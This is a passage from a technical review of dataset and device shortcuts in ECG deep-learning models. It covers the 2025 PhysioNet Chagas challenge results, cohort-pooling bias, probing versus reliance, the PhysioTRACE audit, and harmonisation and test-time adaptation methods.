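Chagas disease, a parasitic infection common in Latin America, creates this problem. *Screening for Chagas disease from the electrocardiogram using a deep neural network* (Jidling, Gedon and colleagues, 2023) reports that 20–40% of infected people develop cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. Its typical ECG signs include right bundle branch block together with left anterior fascicular block. Blood tests can detect the infection before cardiomyopathy develops, but testing capacity is limited, so a model that picks out likely cases from ECGs would be useful.

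The George B. Moody PhysioNet Challenge, an annual competition in medical signal analysis, set this task in 2025. Reyna, Saghafi and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Chagas disease from the ECG*, report that 111 teams took part. The organisers published three training datasets and kept three others hidden. The figures for the hidden sets before processing come from a preprint, Reyna, Koscova and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG*:

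| Dataset | Use | Recordings | Sampling rate | Basis of the Chagas label | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODE-15%, Brazil | Training | 335,621 | 400 Hz | Patients' own reports | 1.9% |
| SaMi-Trop, Brazil | Training | 1,631 | 400 Hz | Blood tests | 100% |
| PTB-XL, Germany | Training | 21,779 | 500 Hz | Presumed negative | 0% |
| REDS-II, Brazil | Validation and test | 1,979 | 300 Hz | Blood tests | 53% |
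| SaMi-Trop 3, Brazil | Test | 3,854 | 300–1,000 Hz | Blood tests | 28.5% |
| ELSA-Brasil, Brazil | Test | 13,739 | 300 Hz | Blood tests | 2.0% |

Nobody tested the German patients in PTB-XL for Chagas disease, but the disease is so rare in Europe that the negative label is almost certainly right for nearly all of them. A team that wanted reliable labels therefore had to take its positives from SaMi-Trop and its negatives from PTB-XL. The two datasets differ in country, decade and mains frequency, and PhysioNet's *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* also reports a difference in length: most SaMi-Trop recordings last 7.3 or 10.2 seconds, and all PTB-XL recordings last 10. CODE-15% differs less from SaMi-Trop because the same Brazilian telehealth network recorded both, but its labels depend on patients knowing that they were infected.

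The organisers tested how easily software could tell the six datasets apart. They took 200 recordings from each, resampled them to 250 Hz, and divided each lead by its standard deviation to remove differences in amplitude. They then used a random forest to identify the dataset from the strength of the signal at each frequency, without using the shape of the heartbeat. It distinguished the datasets well, although it confused some REDS-II and SaMi-Trop 3 recordings. Frequencies near 60 and 120 Hz, where mains interference appears in Brazil, were among the most important.

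The organisers altered the hidden data to stop models from benefiting from such differences. They duplicated negative recordings in REDS-II and SaMi-Trop 3 until about 2% of the recordings in every hidden set were positive. They also added noise, filtered the signals, and changed the sampling rates and storage formats at random. The differences remained in the public training data.

### Scores on the hidden data

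The score reflects how many patients Brazil can test. A model ranks all recordings by the probability of Chagas disease, and the score is

score = positive recordings in the top 5% / all positive recordings

Random ranking scores about 0.05. A perfect model scores 1, because the 2% of recordings that are positive all fit into the top 5%. In ELSA-Brasil, the top 5% is 686 recordings, and random choice would find 14 of the 280 positives.

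The median score was 0.279 on the validation part of REDS-II, which teams could use repeatedly while developing their models. It was 0.275 on the test part of REDS-II, 0.236 on SaMi-Trop 3 and 0.100 on ELSA-Brasil. The next table includes two models from outside the competition: an earlier network by Jidling and colleagues, and a classifier trained on the 150 diagnostic scores from a frozen ECGFounder.

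| Model | REDS-II (test) | SaMi-Trop 3 | ELSA-Brasil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median team | 0.275 | 0.236 | 0.100 |
| Winning team, Biomed-Cardio | 0.468 | 0.376 | 0.125 |
| Average output of the ten best entries | 0.389 | 0.351 | 0.146 |
| ECGFounder with a classifier | 0.314 | 0.283 | 0.129 |
| Network by Jidling and colleagues | 0.114 | 0.089 | 0.118 |

The winner scored four times as high as the older network on REDS-II but hardly higher on ELSA-Brasil. The best score on ELSA-Brasil was 0.164, meaning that 46 of the 280 infected people were ranked in the top 5%. REDS-II scores are less precise than the number of test recordings suggests. The REDS-II test set had 560 original recordings, half of them negative, and the organisers expanded it to 13,720 by including about 48 slightly different versions of each negative recording. One uninfected person with an unusual ECG could therefore fill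 dozens of places in the top 5%.

Diagnosis and dataset almost completely coincide in the training data of *Domain-Adversarial Pretrained Encoder for ECG-Based Chagas Disease Screening* (Dong, Bao and colleagues, 2025). The team left out CODE-15% because its labels were unreliable and trained only on SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL. They gave all recordings the same length, sampling rate and scale, and removed mains hum with a 0.5–45 Hz filter. A simple classifier for Chagas disease still overfitted quickly, which they took as a sign of hidden differences between the datasets. They then added adversarial training, which penalises an encoder for keeping information about the dataset. The average score in five-fold cross-validation was 0.824, but the scores on the hidden data were 0.246 for REDS-II, 0.173 for SaMi-Trop 3 and 0.100 for ELSA-Brasil.

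The size of that drop is uncertain. About 7% of Dong and colleagues' training recordings were positive, so if the folds had the same proportion of positives, the top 5% of recordings could have included at most 72% of the positives. The score of 0.824 must come from a different proportion or a different calculation. They attribute the decline partly to the close link between label and dataset. They also had only 286 positive recordings with a normal ECG, so their model had few examples of infection without visible heart disease.

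### Two explanations for the fall on ELSA-Brasil

The models may have learned differences between sources instead of signs of the disease. Reyna and colleagues write that teams generally did not account for differences between the databases unrelated to Chagas disease. Learning these differences does not help on the hidden sets, where every source has the same share of positives, and it can lower the score if the learned features vary within a source, as in hospital C.

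But a shortcut explains the gap between internal and hidden results better than it explains the final drop on ELSA-Brasil. REDS-II was also absent from the training data, so a shortcut should already have failed there. SaMi-Trop 3, with its variety of sampling rates, exposed the models to at least as much unfamiliar equipment, yet the median fell only from 0.275 to 0.236. However, the preprint lists different machines and collection practices among the possible reasons for the ELSA-Brasil results.

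The organisers' main explanation is that the patients differed. ELSA-Brasil recruited active and retired civil servants, whom the organisers' 2025 conference paper describes as largely free of symptoms, without Chagas cardiomyopathy or known cardiovascular disease. REDS-II and SaMi-Trop 3 included many patients with cardiomyopathy. A model that relies on signs of heart damage cannot detect Chagas infection in patients whose hearts are undamaged.

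Jidling and colleagues provide the best evidence for this, with their older network. They trained it on SaMi-Trop and on the full Brazilian collection from which CODE-15% comes, and tested it on the original REDS-II and ELSA-Brasil recordings:

| Who counts as positive | AUROC on REDS-II | AUROC on ELSA-Brasil |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone infected | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Only patients with Chagas cardiomyopathy | 0.82 | 0.77 |

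Among infected people, 43% had cardiomyopathy in REDS-II but only 16% (46 of 280) in ELSA-Brasil. These figures imply an AUROC of about 0.55, close to chance, for infected people without cardiomyopathy in ELSA-Brasil. If cardiomyopathy had been as common in ELSA-Brasil as in REDS-II, the network's overall AUROC there would have been about 0.65. The lower share of cardiomyopathy thus accounts for roughly 0.06 of the 0.09 difference between the two datasets. This estimate is rough because the AUROC for the 46 patients with cardiomyopathy has a confidence interval of 0.68 to 0.85.

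Symptoms do not explain another result in the same study. Jidling and colleagues chose a threshold that gave 90% specificity on their validation data, but specificity on ELSA-Brasil was 76%. A lack of symptoms would make infected people harder to find, but it should not cause more false alarms among uninfected civil servants. They were about the same age on average as the patients in the training collection and were probably healthier. A difference in the recordings may have raised their scores. If it raised everyone's scores equally, the competition score would not change, because it depends only on the ranking.

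Differences in labeling could also have contributed. REDS-II required two different positive blood tests, while ELSA-Brasil required only one. If a single test wrongly flagged 0.5% of uninfected people, nearly 70 of the 280 positives would not be infected, and a model could identify them only by chance.

Several comparisons would help to separate these explanations. The most direct is to score the competition models separately on patients with and without cardiomyopathy. If the models detect cardiomyopathy equally well in both ELSA-Brasil and REDS-II, differences between the patients explain most of the fall. Researchers could also train a model only on ELSA-Brasil, so that it could not use differences between datasets. A score near 0.1 would suggest that these ECGs contain little more information about the infection, although 280 positives are few to train on. They could also train the same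 network once on CODE-15% alone and once on all three datasets. If the network trained on all three did worse only on ELSA-Brasil, that would point to a learned source difference. Tests of reliance address whether a given model uses such information.

ECGFounder's result is weak evidence that the patients contribute to the drop in performance. Its classifier received only 150 diagnostic scores per recording, which can carry less information about the equipment than a raw signal can, yet its performance still fell from 0.314 to 0.129.

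### When pooling cohorts biases a model

The Chagas data are an extreme case, since one training dataset was entirely positive and another entirely negative. Mørch-Pedersen, Nørregaard and Graff (2026), in *Pooling cohorts for deep learning analysis*, studied a more ordinary mixture of 70,075 twelve-lead ECGs from four Danish cohorts and UK Biobank. They trained a convolutional network with five-fold cross-validation to identify each recording's cohort. Its accuracy was 93.4% and its F1 score was 77.1%. F1 is less sensitive than accuracy to unequal cohort sizes, so the lower figure suggests that the network was less reliable on the smaller cohorts.

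Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues could not trace the network's success to any known factor, including the recording device, the software, age, sex and other illnesses. Cohorts matched on those characteristics may therefore still be distinguishable, which agrees with the clustering that Plagwitz and colleagues found after matching.

They then tested whether this matters for a medical prediction. They compared sex, which is easy to predict from an ECG, with diabetes, which is hard, and distributed the outcomes either equally or unequally across cohorts. Bias appeared only when the outcome was both hard to predict and unevenly distributed, the same combination that caused the damage for hospital C in the table. The study compared only two outcomes, so it does not show how hard a prediction has to be before pooling becomes risky.

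Infection without cardiomyopathy meets both conditions because its AUROC is near 0.55 and its training prevalence is 100% in one dataset and 0% in another. Atrial fibrillation is safer because its ECG signs are strong, although a shift between sources can still make the decision threshold unsuitable.

Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues recommend training a baseline model to separate the cohorts, so that researchers can judge how much of a result the cohort alone could explain. If two cohorts of equal size have diabetes rates of 5% and 15%, three quarters of the people with diabetes are in the second cohort, compared with 47% of those without. A model that recognised only the cohort would have an AUROC for diabetes of (1 + 0.75 − 0.47) / 2, or 0.64. A diabetes model with an AUROC of 0.66 on the pooled data would then be little better than the cohort model.

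### Estimating the loss without external data

Ong Ly and colleagues propose a way to predict how a model will do elsewhere when no other hospital's data are available. They shuffle the samples within each recording, separately for each lead and afresh in every round of training. Shuffling destroys the P waves, QRS complexes and rhythm, but keeps the same set of voltages. A second network learns the diagnosis from the shuffled recordings, and any success above chance counts as a sign of acquisition bias. The estimate is

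estimated external AUROC = AUROC on normal data − AUROC on shuffled data + 0.5

On average across X-rays, CT scans, lung sounds, medical notes and ECGs, the estimate was 0.04 below the AUROC on real external data, while the ordinary test result was 0.20 above it.

The method did worst on its only ECG test. A network trained on PTB-XL had an AUROC of 0.90, and its counterpart trained on shuffled recordings had 0.88, so the method's estimate of the network's AUROC on outside data was 0.52. The actual AUROC on a Russian database of 157 patients was 0.70. The estimate was therefore 0.18 too low, almost as large an error as that of the uncorrected AUROC, which was 0.20 too high.

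A likely reason is that shuffled ECGs still contain real signs of disease. Tall QRS complexes, which indicate hypertrophy, produce more extreme voltages, and these remain after shuffling. A wide QRS complex also changes how often each voltage occurs. The network trained on shuffled PTB-XL recordings reached 0.60 on shuffled recordings from the Russian database, compared with 0.45 to 0.53 for the other kinds of data. Some of what the method counted as bias therefore carried over to recordings from another country.

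Shuffling can also miss shortcuts. Mains hum and filter settings affect the order of the samples, so shuffling removes most of their traces along with the heartbeat. It would have largely removed the frequencies that identified the Chagas datasets, so the method could have missed a model's dependence on them.

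## Testing whether a classifier uses information about a recording's origin

The models for Chagas disease scored poorly on ELSA-Brasil, and software could tell their training datasets apart partly by mains hum. Neither fact proves that the models used the hum. Three properties are easy to confuse:

- decodability: a probe can tell from the embedding where a recording came from
- transfer: a classifier keeps its performance on recordings from a new source
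- reliance: a classifier's decisions depend on where a recording came from

Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, define use, their word for reliance, by what would happen if someone changed one property and nothing else. A classifier *f* uses a property *M* of its input *O* if, for some values *m*₁ and *m*₂,

*P*(*f*(*O*) | do(*M* = *m*₁)) ≠ *P*(*f*(*O*) | do(*M* = *m*₂))

The notation do(·) means someone sets a variable's value instead of observing it. For an ECG, this would mean recording the same heartbeat on two machines and comparing the classifier's outputs.

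To prove that decodability does not imply use, they consider an embedding made of two independent numbers, *M* and *Z*, and a classifier that predicts from the sign of *Z* alone. A probe can recover *M* perfectly, but changing *M* never changes a prediction. The original four-cloud example is the same case, with the dataset on one axis and the diagnosis on the other.

### Decodability and reliance

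In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied six frozen encoders using 230,697 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. Probes identified the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.942. When the researchers subtracted the part of each embedding that a linear model could predict from sex and retrained the classifiers for ten X-ray findings, AUROC fell by less than 0.001 on average. Heart failure was harder to decode (AUROC 0.774), but removing it lowered the classifiers' AUROC by 0.018, the most of any of the 24 characteristics tested.

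The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding, measured by the odds ratio, explained 51% of the variation in these losses. Decodability added less than one percentage point. However, Kim and colleagues retrained the classifiers after each removal, so a small loss means that a retrained classifier can perform nearly as well without the information, though the original classifier may still have used it.

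Site can be highly decodable without pretraining. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) used probes on three versions of one network to predict where a brain scan was made. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.948 and 0.926 on two pretrained versions and 0.956 on an untrained one. The raw scan, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points, gave a score of 0.95 without any network.

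Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, found the same problem when they looked for information about race. Probes on a disease model's features had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.80, depending on the racial group. Probes on features from a network trained only on everyday photographs did almost as well, at 0.77 to 0.79. They conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a classifier uses the information.

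Unless a probe is good enough, its failure to find information about a recording's origin doesn't show that the classifier ignores that information. After Kim and colleagues removed information about sex with a linear method, a small neural network could still identify sex with an AUROC of 0.97, so a nonlinear classifier could use information that a linear probe misses. A probe can also miss information because there is too little data. In Su and Zhang's own application, a benchmark on the intentions of drones, the test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, so the observed correlation of 0.08 was not evidence that the information was absent.

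Some researchers infer harm from decodability. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that models for X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs retain information about age, race and sex, and links this to unequal performance between patient groups. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* makes this link testable by measuring whether fairness gets worse as a model encodes an attribute more strongly. Such a correlation is better evidence than a single probe score. But Kim and colleagues found large performance gaps even though the model did not rely linearly on race. AUROC differed by an average of 0.069 between the best and worst of four racial groups, and removing race from the embeddings left this gap almost unchanged.

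### Transfer and reliance

A fall in performance at a new hospital can have causes other than reliance on provenance, such as different criteria for first-degree atrioventricular block.

A classifier can perform well at a new hospital while still relying on information about a recording's origin. Suppose it has learned that one type of machine records mostly sick patients. If the new hospital also uses that machine for its sickest patients, the classifier will do well there by recognizing the machine, and will fail only when the hospital changes which patients it uses the machine for.

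### Provenance information in bits, compared with transfer

To compare decodability with transfer, Mussabayeva and colleagues needed a probe score that allows for unequal group sizes. They used the probability that a logistic regression gives to the correct source:

LPI = (1/*N*) Σᵢ log₂ [ *q*(*u*ᵢ | *z*ᵢ) / *q*₀(*u*ᵢ) ]

LPI stands for linear provenance information, *u*ᵢ is the true source of recording *i*, *z*ᵢ is its embedding, *q* is the probe's probability, and *q*₀ is the share of that source in the training data. The average runs over *N* test recordings. If two devices are equally common, a probe that gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 scores log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, and one that gives it 0.1 scores −2.32 bits. A probe that always answers 50% scores 0, and one that always gives the correct device a probability of 1 scores 1. Because overconfident mistakes lower the score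 so much, the researchers first adjusted the probe's confidence on separate validation data.

They computed LPI for eight encoders on EEG responses from three experiments and for seven encoders on PTB-XL, where the source was one of three recording sites. For transfer, they trained a classifier on one source and tested it on another:

| Data | Encoder | LPI, bits | AUROC on the same source | AUROC on other sources |
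|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG responses | Trained on the task | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| EEG responses | Masked reconstruction | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| EEG responses | CBraMod | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| PTB-XL | Trained on the task | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| PTB-XL | Masked reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| PTB-XL | ECGFounder | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| PTB-XL | MERL | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The relationship between source information and transfer changed sign between benchmarks. In the EEG data, encoders with more information about the source transferred worse, but in PTB-XL, the encoder with the least information transferred worst and the one with the most transferred well.

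The positive relation in PTB-XL depends on one weak encoder. Masked reconstruction did almost as badly on its own sites as on new ones, so the change of site does not explain its poor performance. Among the other six encoders, the two with the most site information transferred slightly worse than the four with little. The EEG result is also uncertain because all 15,312 test trials came from four people. Treating the trials as independent would have made the confidence intervals 14 to 31 times too narrow. The data therefore do not establish a positive relation, but one encoder had almost no site information and still transferred poorly, so a low LPI does not guarantee good performance elsewhere.

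### The PhysioTRACE audit

Testing whether a classifier relies on a property requires changing something and observing how the classifier behaves. In an early example, *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed a property from the internal representations of the language model BERT and measured the effect on the model's predictions. In these experiments, how well a probe could detect a property did not correlate with how much the task depended on it.

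PhysioTRACE (Mussabayeva et al., September 2026) also removes information, but only after checking whether the classifier relies on it. The four steps of the audit are Recover, Stress, Intervene and Verify. Recover measures decodability, as above, and does not affect the verdict.

For the Stress step, the researchers train two linear classifiers on the same frozen embeddings. The "exposed" classifier learns from the recordings as they are, including any association between device and diagnosis. For the "control" classifier, they weight the training recordings so that device and diagnosis become independent:

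weight = *P*(*y*) *P*(*u*) / *P*(*y*, *u*)

where *y* is the diagnosis and *u* the device. Sick patients on a device that mostly recorded healthy people count for more, so knowing the device no longer helps to predict the diagnosis. Neither classifier changes after this point.

The researchers then test both classifiers on the same held-out recordings under different weights. The association between device and diagnosis is kept, removed or reversed, while the overall share of each device and each diagnosis stays fixed. The weight of recording *i* is proportional to

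π(*y*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ) / *p*(*y*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ)

where π is the desired share of that combination and *p* is its actual share in the test set.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 recordings, 500 from device A and 500 from device B, and half of all recordings are normal:

| Combination | Actual number | Association removed: desired number and weight | Association reversed: desired number and weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, device A | 400 | 250, weight 0.625 | 100, weight 0.25 |
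| Abnormal, device A | 100 | 250, weight 2.5 | 400, weight 4 |
| Normal, device B | 100 | 250, weight 2.5 | 400, weight 4 |
| Abnormal, device B | 400 | 250, weight 0.625 | 100, weight 0.25 |

AUROC compares every abnormal recording with every normal one. Suppose the exposed classifier ranks 85% of pairs correctly when both recordings come from the same device. If it also gives higher scores to recordings from device B, it might rank 95% of pairs correctly when the abnormal recording is from B and the normal one is from A, but only 65% in the opposite case. With the original association, these three kinds of pair make up 32%, 64% and 4% of the total, respectively, so AUROC is 0.906. Reversing the association swaps the 64% and the 4%, and AUROC falls to 0.726.

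Suppose the control classifier's figures are 85%, 90% and 80%. Its AUROC falls from 0.880 to 0.820. It can fall even without a learned device bonus, for example because abnormal ECGs on device B come from sicker patients and are easier to recognise. Excess vulnerability, *G*, subtracts this shared loss:

*D* = AUROC with the association kept − AUROC with it reversed

*G* = *D*(exposed) − *D*(control)

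In the example, *G* = 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.12. The recordings, labels and embeddings are the same throughout, so *G* reflects what the exposed classifier learned from the association. In the ECG tests, Mussabayeva and colleagues required *G* to be at least 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval above zero, before concluding that a classifier relied on information about a recording's origin.

To remove the device information, they look for the direction in the embedding space that best separates the devices. If patients on one device are sicker, a simple device probe would partly find the direction of the disease. They therefore subtract the average embedding of each diagnosis from the training embeddings before they train the probe. The removal itself is

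*z*′ = *z* − *W*⁺ *U* *U*ᵀ *W* (*z* − *μ*)

where *μ* is the average of the data used to find the direction, *W* rescales the embedding so that every direction varies equally, *U* is the device direction, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. The effect is to set one coordinate of the embedding to a constant and leave the rest alone. The two classifiers then receive the altered embeddings without retraining.

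In the Verify step, the removal must pass two checks. It must lower *G* by more than removing any of a set of random directions does, because deleting part of an embedding could change *G* by accident. It must also not reduce ordinary performance by more than a limit set in advance. For ECGs, the control classifier's AUROC, with the association removed, may fall by at most 0.01, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. The possible verdicts are no reliance, reliance with an accepted remedy, and reliance with a refused remedy.

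### A test with a known shortcut

Mussabayeva and colleagues first tried the audit on EEGs, where they could create the shortcut themselves. An EEG measures each electrode's voltage relative to a reference, which software can change after recording. They prepared three versions of each recording, each with a different reference, and trained the exposed classifiers on data in which one reference was associated with abnormal EEGs.

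For one kind of encoder, reversing the association lowered the exposed classifier's AUROC from 0.836 to 0.611, while the control's stayed at 0.774. *G* was 0.225. Changing only the reference changed the exposed classifier's decision for 44.5% of recordings and the control's for 13.8%. For one normal recording, the predicted probability of being abnormal was 76% with the first reference, and 14% and 19% with the others.

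After the researchers removed the reference information, *G* fell to 0.001. The AUROC in ordinary transfer tests, which train on one reference and test on another, changed by less than 0.002. These tests could not have revealed the reliance on reference information, because a classifier trained on a single reference cannot learn an association between reference and diagnosis.

### Two devices in PTB-XL

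The ECG audit used the 8,888 PTB-XL recordings mentioned earlier, which came from 7,237 patients and two devices at one site. The task was to separate normal from abnormal ECGs. With 82% normal recordings on one device and 29% on the other, the odds of a normal ECG were about 11 times higher on the first. Mussabayeva and colleagues tested ECGFounder and CLEF-Small, a contrastive encoder that uses only lead II. All AUROCs are averages over five test folds that share no patients:

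| Encoder | Classifier | Association kept | Association removed | Association reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder | Control | 0.936 | 0.914 | 0.895 |
| ECGFounder | Exposed | 0.943 | 0.910 | 0.878 |
| ECGFounder | Exposed, without the device direction | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.913 |
| CLEF-Small | Control | 0.884 | 0.856 | 0.831 |
| CLEF-Small | Exposed | 0.903 | 0.845 | 0.790 |
| CLEF-Small | Exposed, without the device direction | 0.805 | 0.828 | 0.847 |

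The verdicts covered all three possibilities:

| Encoder and devices | *G* | *G* after removal | Change in ordinary AUROC | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder, main pair | 0.023 | 0.002 | −0.004 | Reliance, remedy accepted |
| CLEF-Small, main pair | 0.060 | 0.022 | −0.039 | Reliance, remedy refused |
| ECGFounder, pair with almost no association | 0.00007 | Not tested | Not tested | No reliance |

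ECGFounder's exposed classifier lost 0.065 in AUROC when the association reversed, but the control lost 0.041, so most of the loss was not excess vulnerability. Removing one direction reduced *G* by 91%, more than removing any of 100 random directions did. At a hospital where the association persists, removing that direction lowers the exposed classifier's AUROC from 0.943 to 0.911 because the classifier loses a shortcut that still works there.

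CLEF-Small's *G* was about 2.6 times as high as ECGFounder's, although the device was harder to identify from its embeddings (the AUROC within a diagnostic group was 0.90, compared with 0.96 for ECGFounder). CLEF-Small was also worse at diagnosis. That may explain its higher *G*, because a classifier with weaker signs of disease can gain more from a shortcut, as in the example of hospital C, but two encoders are too few to tell.

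Removing CLEF-Small's device direction also worked better than removing any of the 100 random directions, but it lowered ordinary AUROC by 0.039, nearly four times the permitted loss. After the removal, the classifier did better with the association reversed (0.847) than with it kept (0.805), which suggests that the direction contained information about disease as well. Other methods of removing dataset information could have the same effect.

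The pair with almost no association came from another site, where the odds of a normal ECG were nearly the same on both devices (a ratio of 1.04). The researchers tested this pair with reweighting that made its association as strong as the main pair's. The exposed classifier was no more vulnerable than the control, so reweighting alone does not create a high *G*. The result fits *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026), which found that models' reliance on shortcuts depended on how strongly the shortcut and the diagnosis were associated in training.

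### Device, recording year and patient mix

The main weakness of the ECG audit is that a classifier without any ECG signal was just as vulnerable. Mussabayeva and colleagues trained one on only age, sex and recording year, and its *G* was 0.061, far above ECGFounder's 0.023 and about the same as CLEF-Small's 0.060. This classifier had no access to filters, noise or any other trace of the device, so its vulnerability must arise because the two devices recorded different patients in different years.

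The two encoders differ more clearly when the comparison is limited to 1990 to 1999, when both devices were in use. On these 7,324 recordings, ECGFounder's *G* was 0.014, only 0.004 higher than that of the classifier with age, sex and year. CLEF-Small's *G* was 0.050, or 0.040 higher. CLEF-Small's classifier therefore seems to use information in the signal beyond age, sex and year. That information could still reflect differences in illness or clinical routine rather than the device.

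Label errors may also contribute. On the 3,147 recordings whose labels a person had checked, *G* fell to 0.002 for ECGFounder and 0.006 for CLEF-Small, both below the threshold for reliance. Some PTB-XL reports are machine-generated, so errors in unchecked labels could depend on the device. But the checked subset had as few as seven test recordings for some combinations of device and diagnosis, too few for a firm conclusion.

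A hospital that only wants to know whether a classifier will keep working has less need to know why recordings from different sources differ, since recording year and patient mix are no more stable than equipment. The cause is important for choosing a remedy, because removing the trace of a filter loses no medical information, but removing a direction in the representation that reflects age or illness can make the diagnosis worse.

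Recordings of the same patients on both machines would separate these causes, as the three versions of each EEG did, but PTB-XL has no such pairs. Rahbar cites a study that scanned the same people's brains at several sites. Differences in equipment and in whom the sites recruited were each about as large as the effects of the psychiatric disorders under study.

The audit also covers only the devices in the data. A new machine that shifted every embedding along the diagnosis axis, as in the four-cloud example, would harm even a classifier with no shortcut. *G* would not capture this harm, because it measures only harm from a learned association between known devices and the diagnosis.

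## Methods for reducing dataset information, and their limits

The PhysioTRACE audit removed device information from finished embeddings, but for one of its two encoders this reduced diagnostic accuracy too much. Researchers can also act earlier, when they prepare the signals or train the encoder, or later, when they apply a model at a new hospital. Some of these methods need only the training data, while others need recordings or even diagnoses from the new hospital.

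### Harmonised signals and simulated devices

Harmonisation converts all recordings to the same format, and it needs no diagnoses and no data from the new hospital. For the 2025 competition on Chagas disease, Wang, Syversen and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Domain Adversarial Learning to Identify Chagas Disease from ECG*, resampled every recording to 500 Hz, kept frequencies from 1 to 30 Hz, and applied notch filters at both 50 and 60 Hz. Using both notch filters removes the same frequencies from every recording, whereas filtering only at the local mains frequency would create a new difference between countries. But harmonisation cannot undo changes that a machine's own filter made to the ST segment.

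Augmentation randomly alters the training recordings to make traces of the recording equipment unreliable as clues. Haidamous, Hempel and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Chagas Disease from the ECG with Sharpness Aware Minimization*, made one to three changes to each recording. They added noise or real baseline drift, blanked out up to three leads, or rounded the voltages to between 256 and 1,024 levels to imitate coarser storage. In cross-validation, this raised the competition score from 0.712 to 0.731 but lowered F1 from 0.511 to 0.471. These results come from the training datasets, so they are weak evidence of performance at new hospitals.

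*Cross-dataset ECG classification using deep metric learning* adds mirrored copies of the training recordings. Mirroring reverses the trace in time, which no ECG machine does, so the better results on a fourth dataset are not evidence that simulating devices helps.

Developers can also imitate one particular device. *A Wearable ECG Device for Differentiating Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* (2026) passed 30 public recordings through a simulation of the wearable's signal chain, for testing rather than training. The simulation changed no patient's classification, but all 30 patients had the same classification, so a program that always gave that answer would also have passed. The two measurements behind the classification showed no significant change either, which is better evidence.

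### Balanced diagnoses and more sources

Balancing makes each diagnosis equally common at every source by selecting or weighting recordings. This requires knowing the diagnosis and source of every training recording. The control classifiers in the PhysioTRACE audit used such weights, which slightly lowered their AUROC when the association between device and diagnosis held but helped when it reversed.

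Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. In the earlier example with 1,000 recordings, 800 had a weight of 0.625 and 200 a weight of 2.5. The usual formula, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², gives an effective sample size of 640, so the weighted data are about as informative as 640 unweighted recordings. Weighting cannot make up for a combination that is missing altogether.

Drawing equally from each dataset can still leave diagnoses unbalanced. Haidamous and colleagues drew equally from SaMi-Trop, CODE-15% and PTB-XL, but all their labelled positives came from SaMi-Trop, so the dataset still predicted the diagnosis.

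Training on many sources exposes a model to more variety. The master's thesis *Enhancing Cross-Hospital Generalizability of Deep Learning Models in ECG Classification* (Bektanov, 2025) grouped public recordings into five sources, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The average AUROC over 17 diagnoses was 0.97 on held-out recordings from the four training sources and 0.90 on the unseen Chinese source CPSC. Part of this gap may reflect differences in labelling or harder cases at CPSC.

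Training on about 73,000 recordings instead of 18,000 from the same sources did not improve the AUROC on CPSC, which was 0.90 with the larger set and 0.91 with the smaller. The thesis did not vary the number of sources, so it cannot show how much each additional hospital contributes. In contrastive pretraining, mixing sources can even push their embeddings apart unless each batch comes from a single cohort.

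### Normalisation statistics from the new site

Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a stored mean from each internal feature and divide by a stored standard deviation. Both values come from the training data, so they may not suit a hospital whose machines shift the features. Adaptive batch normalisation (AdaBN) replaces them with values computed from the new hospital's recordings, which do not need diagnosis labels.

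In the four-cloud example, this kind of correction would completely repair the shift of −4 along the diagnosis axis if atrial fibrillation is equally common in both datasets. Suppose instead that the equipment is identical but only 20% of B's patients have the disorder. The mean position in B is then 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.8, entirely because of the mix of patients. Subtracting this mean moves every recording in B by +1.8, so normal recordings are centred at −1.2 instead of −3, and the share that the classifier wrongly flags rises from 0.1% to 11.5%.

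Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for ECG Classification*, measured how such methods perform on real ECGs. They trained a ResNet18 on PTB-XL to recognise five abnormalities and normal rhythm, then adapted it to two foreign datasets without using their labels. The scores are macro-F1:

| Method | CPSC 2018, China | Georgia, United States | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.608 | 0.604 | 0.606 |
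| AdaBN | 0.467 | 0.523 | 0.495 |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 0.626 | 0.623 | 0.624 |

AdaBN did more harm on CPSC 2018, where 18% of recordings show atrial fibrillation, compared with 7% in PTB-XL and 6% in Georgia. This fits the worked example, but Jiang and colleagues did not test whether prevalence was the cause.

Their own method adjusts only the scale and offset that each normalisation layer applies after standardising. A slowly changing copy of the network supplies provisional labels, which the method uses only if the signal is clean and every predicted probability is at least 0.2 away from 0.5. It also trains the network to produce similar internal features for a recording and a slightly altered copy of it. The average gain over no adaptation was only 0.018, and the published results omit the variation between the three runs.

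Another method, COME, adjusts the network to make more confident predictions on the new data. In the same comparison, it slightly lowered the average macro-F1, to 0.600. Haidamous and colleagues used it in the Chagas competition and scored 0.144 on the hidden test data, compared with 0.150 for a similar entry without it.

### Fine-tuning on local recordings

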